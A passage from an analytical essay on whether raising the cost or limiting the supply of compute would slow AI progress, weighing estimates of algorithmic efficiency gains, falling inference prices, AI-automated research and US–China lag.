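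Starting sooner is worth more than paying less for energy. A server with eight H100s draws about 7.3 kilowatts on average in this study. At $2 per chip-hour, it earns $16 an hour, or about $2.19 for every kilowatt-hour it uses. Solar power at 41 cents per kilowatt-hour costs 33.5 cents more than the grid, so the revenue from starting a year earlier would cover more than six years of the extra cost. This overstates the benefit, because an owner without power could delay buying the chips or use them elsewhere.

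The result depends on how long the alternatives take to build. If gas plants were available sooner, solar with direct current would be best in only 55% of locations. A government that slowed only grid connections would therefore push many developers towards more expensive on-site power, which would mainly raise their costs rather than delay them. To cause a long delay, it would have to slow on-site generation as well.

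Both studies measure what speed is worth to a company, and both depend on compute staying scarce enough to sell at a good price.

### Does progress follow compute?

Delaying compute delays AI only to the extent that AI progress depends on compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, presents evidence that progress depends on compute less than many people assumed. He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than a fifth of what Grok 4 took a year earlier. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

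One sign of the looser link is that models can improve a great deal after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The gains came largely from reinforcement learning, which can also take a lot of compute, so these comparisons don't show how much came from better methods and how much from more compute.

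Other researchers have estimated how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* puts the reduction at about sixfold a year, and Whitfill and colleagues put it at about 3.5-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets 16-fold to 60-fold by looking only at the models that reached each level with the least compute. That method measures how little compute followers need to reproduce a known result, which is easier than achieving it first.

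The price of a given level of AI performance has also fallen quickly. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a five- to tenfold fall each year, while Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* had earlier found falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. These prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition between sellers. At 13-fold a year, falling prices would cancel out a threefold rise in the cost of compute in about five months for anyone who wanted only today's level of performance. The rise would still delay the frontier, because the same improvements would have taken developers further without the extra cost.

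If algorithms improve at the same rate however much compute developers have, the delays in the first table are too long. Compute grows 2.5-fold and algorithms improve sixfold, so effective compute (compute adjusted for how well developers use it) grows 15-fold. A 20% rise in cost then causes a delay of 25 days instead of 2.4 months, and a threefold rise causes a delay of 5 months instead of 14.

Algorithms may not be independent of compute, however, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and colleagues use a standard economic model of research, in which *A* is the efficiency of algorithms, *E* is the compute available for experiments, and λ and β are positive constants:

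yearly improvement in *A* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

A large β means that each improvement makes the next one much harder to find. In the long run, algorithms in this model improve at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute:

growth rate of *A* = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of *E*

Researchers keep their existing algorithms after a one-off cut in compute, so the delay is short at first. It then lengthens as they run fewer experiments, until it reaches the full figure in the first table. For a 20% rise in cost, the delay would start at about 25 days and grow to 2.4 months.

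Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members used much the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. A single relationship between compute and time horizon explained 91% of the variation within the families. This supports the link between training compute and capability, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The check didn't test the more disputed part of the model, which is whether having less compute for experiments slows the discovery of algorithms.

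### Would scarce compute slow research?

Scarcity can encourage efficiency, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* uses DeepSeek's V3 as an example of progress with limited hardware. AI systems can now do some of the research too. METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. The plausible range for the speedup was 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If developers mainly lacked better ideas, automated researchers could speed up progress without many more chips.

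But automated researchers run on chips, and they need more chips for their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls this the best objection to the idea that software alone could sharply accelerate AI progress. DeepSeek could also build on the leading developers' work.

Some methods work well only at large scale. Epoch AI estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cuts the compute needed for large training runs by a factor of 10 to 50, while many smaller improvements reduce it little or not at all. A developer with few chips might test such a method on a small model and wrongly reject it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees but thinks the effect is modest. He expects that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months,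 and the size of their training runs changes little in that time.

*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* finds a larger effect in a simulation. It compares two companies with fixed compute, one of which has first lost 90% of it. That company takes about six times as long to get from one level of capability to the next, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship holds for small cuts, compute that is 20% more expensive would slow progress by about 15%. With its hardware frozen, the company can't make up the loss by adding compute, so it falls further behind for as long as the freeze lasts. The result relies partly on a poll of AI researchers about how much experiments depend on compute.

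*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of compute that companies use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. In their example of a company without the limit, that share is 64%, so the limit would cut this compute by a factor of 4.3. The first formula gives a delay of 11 to 19 months for such a cut, depending on the growth rate, which is roughly in line with their estimate. No realistic tariff or freight charge would come close to cutting compute by that much.

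If only one country restricted compute, the outcome would also depend on how much the scarcity slowed research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones. Losing half their compute would delay American developers by about three months if algorithms kept improving at the old rate, and eventually by nine if research slowed in proportion. The nine-month delay would lose them the lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. But ChinaTalk also estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans' work, so slower American progress would probably slow them too.
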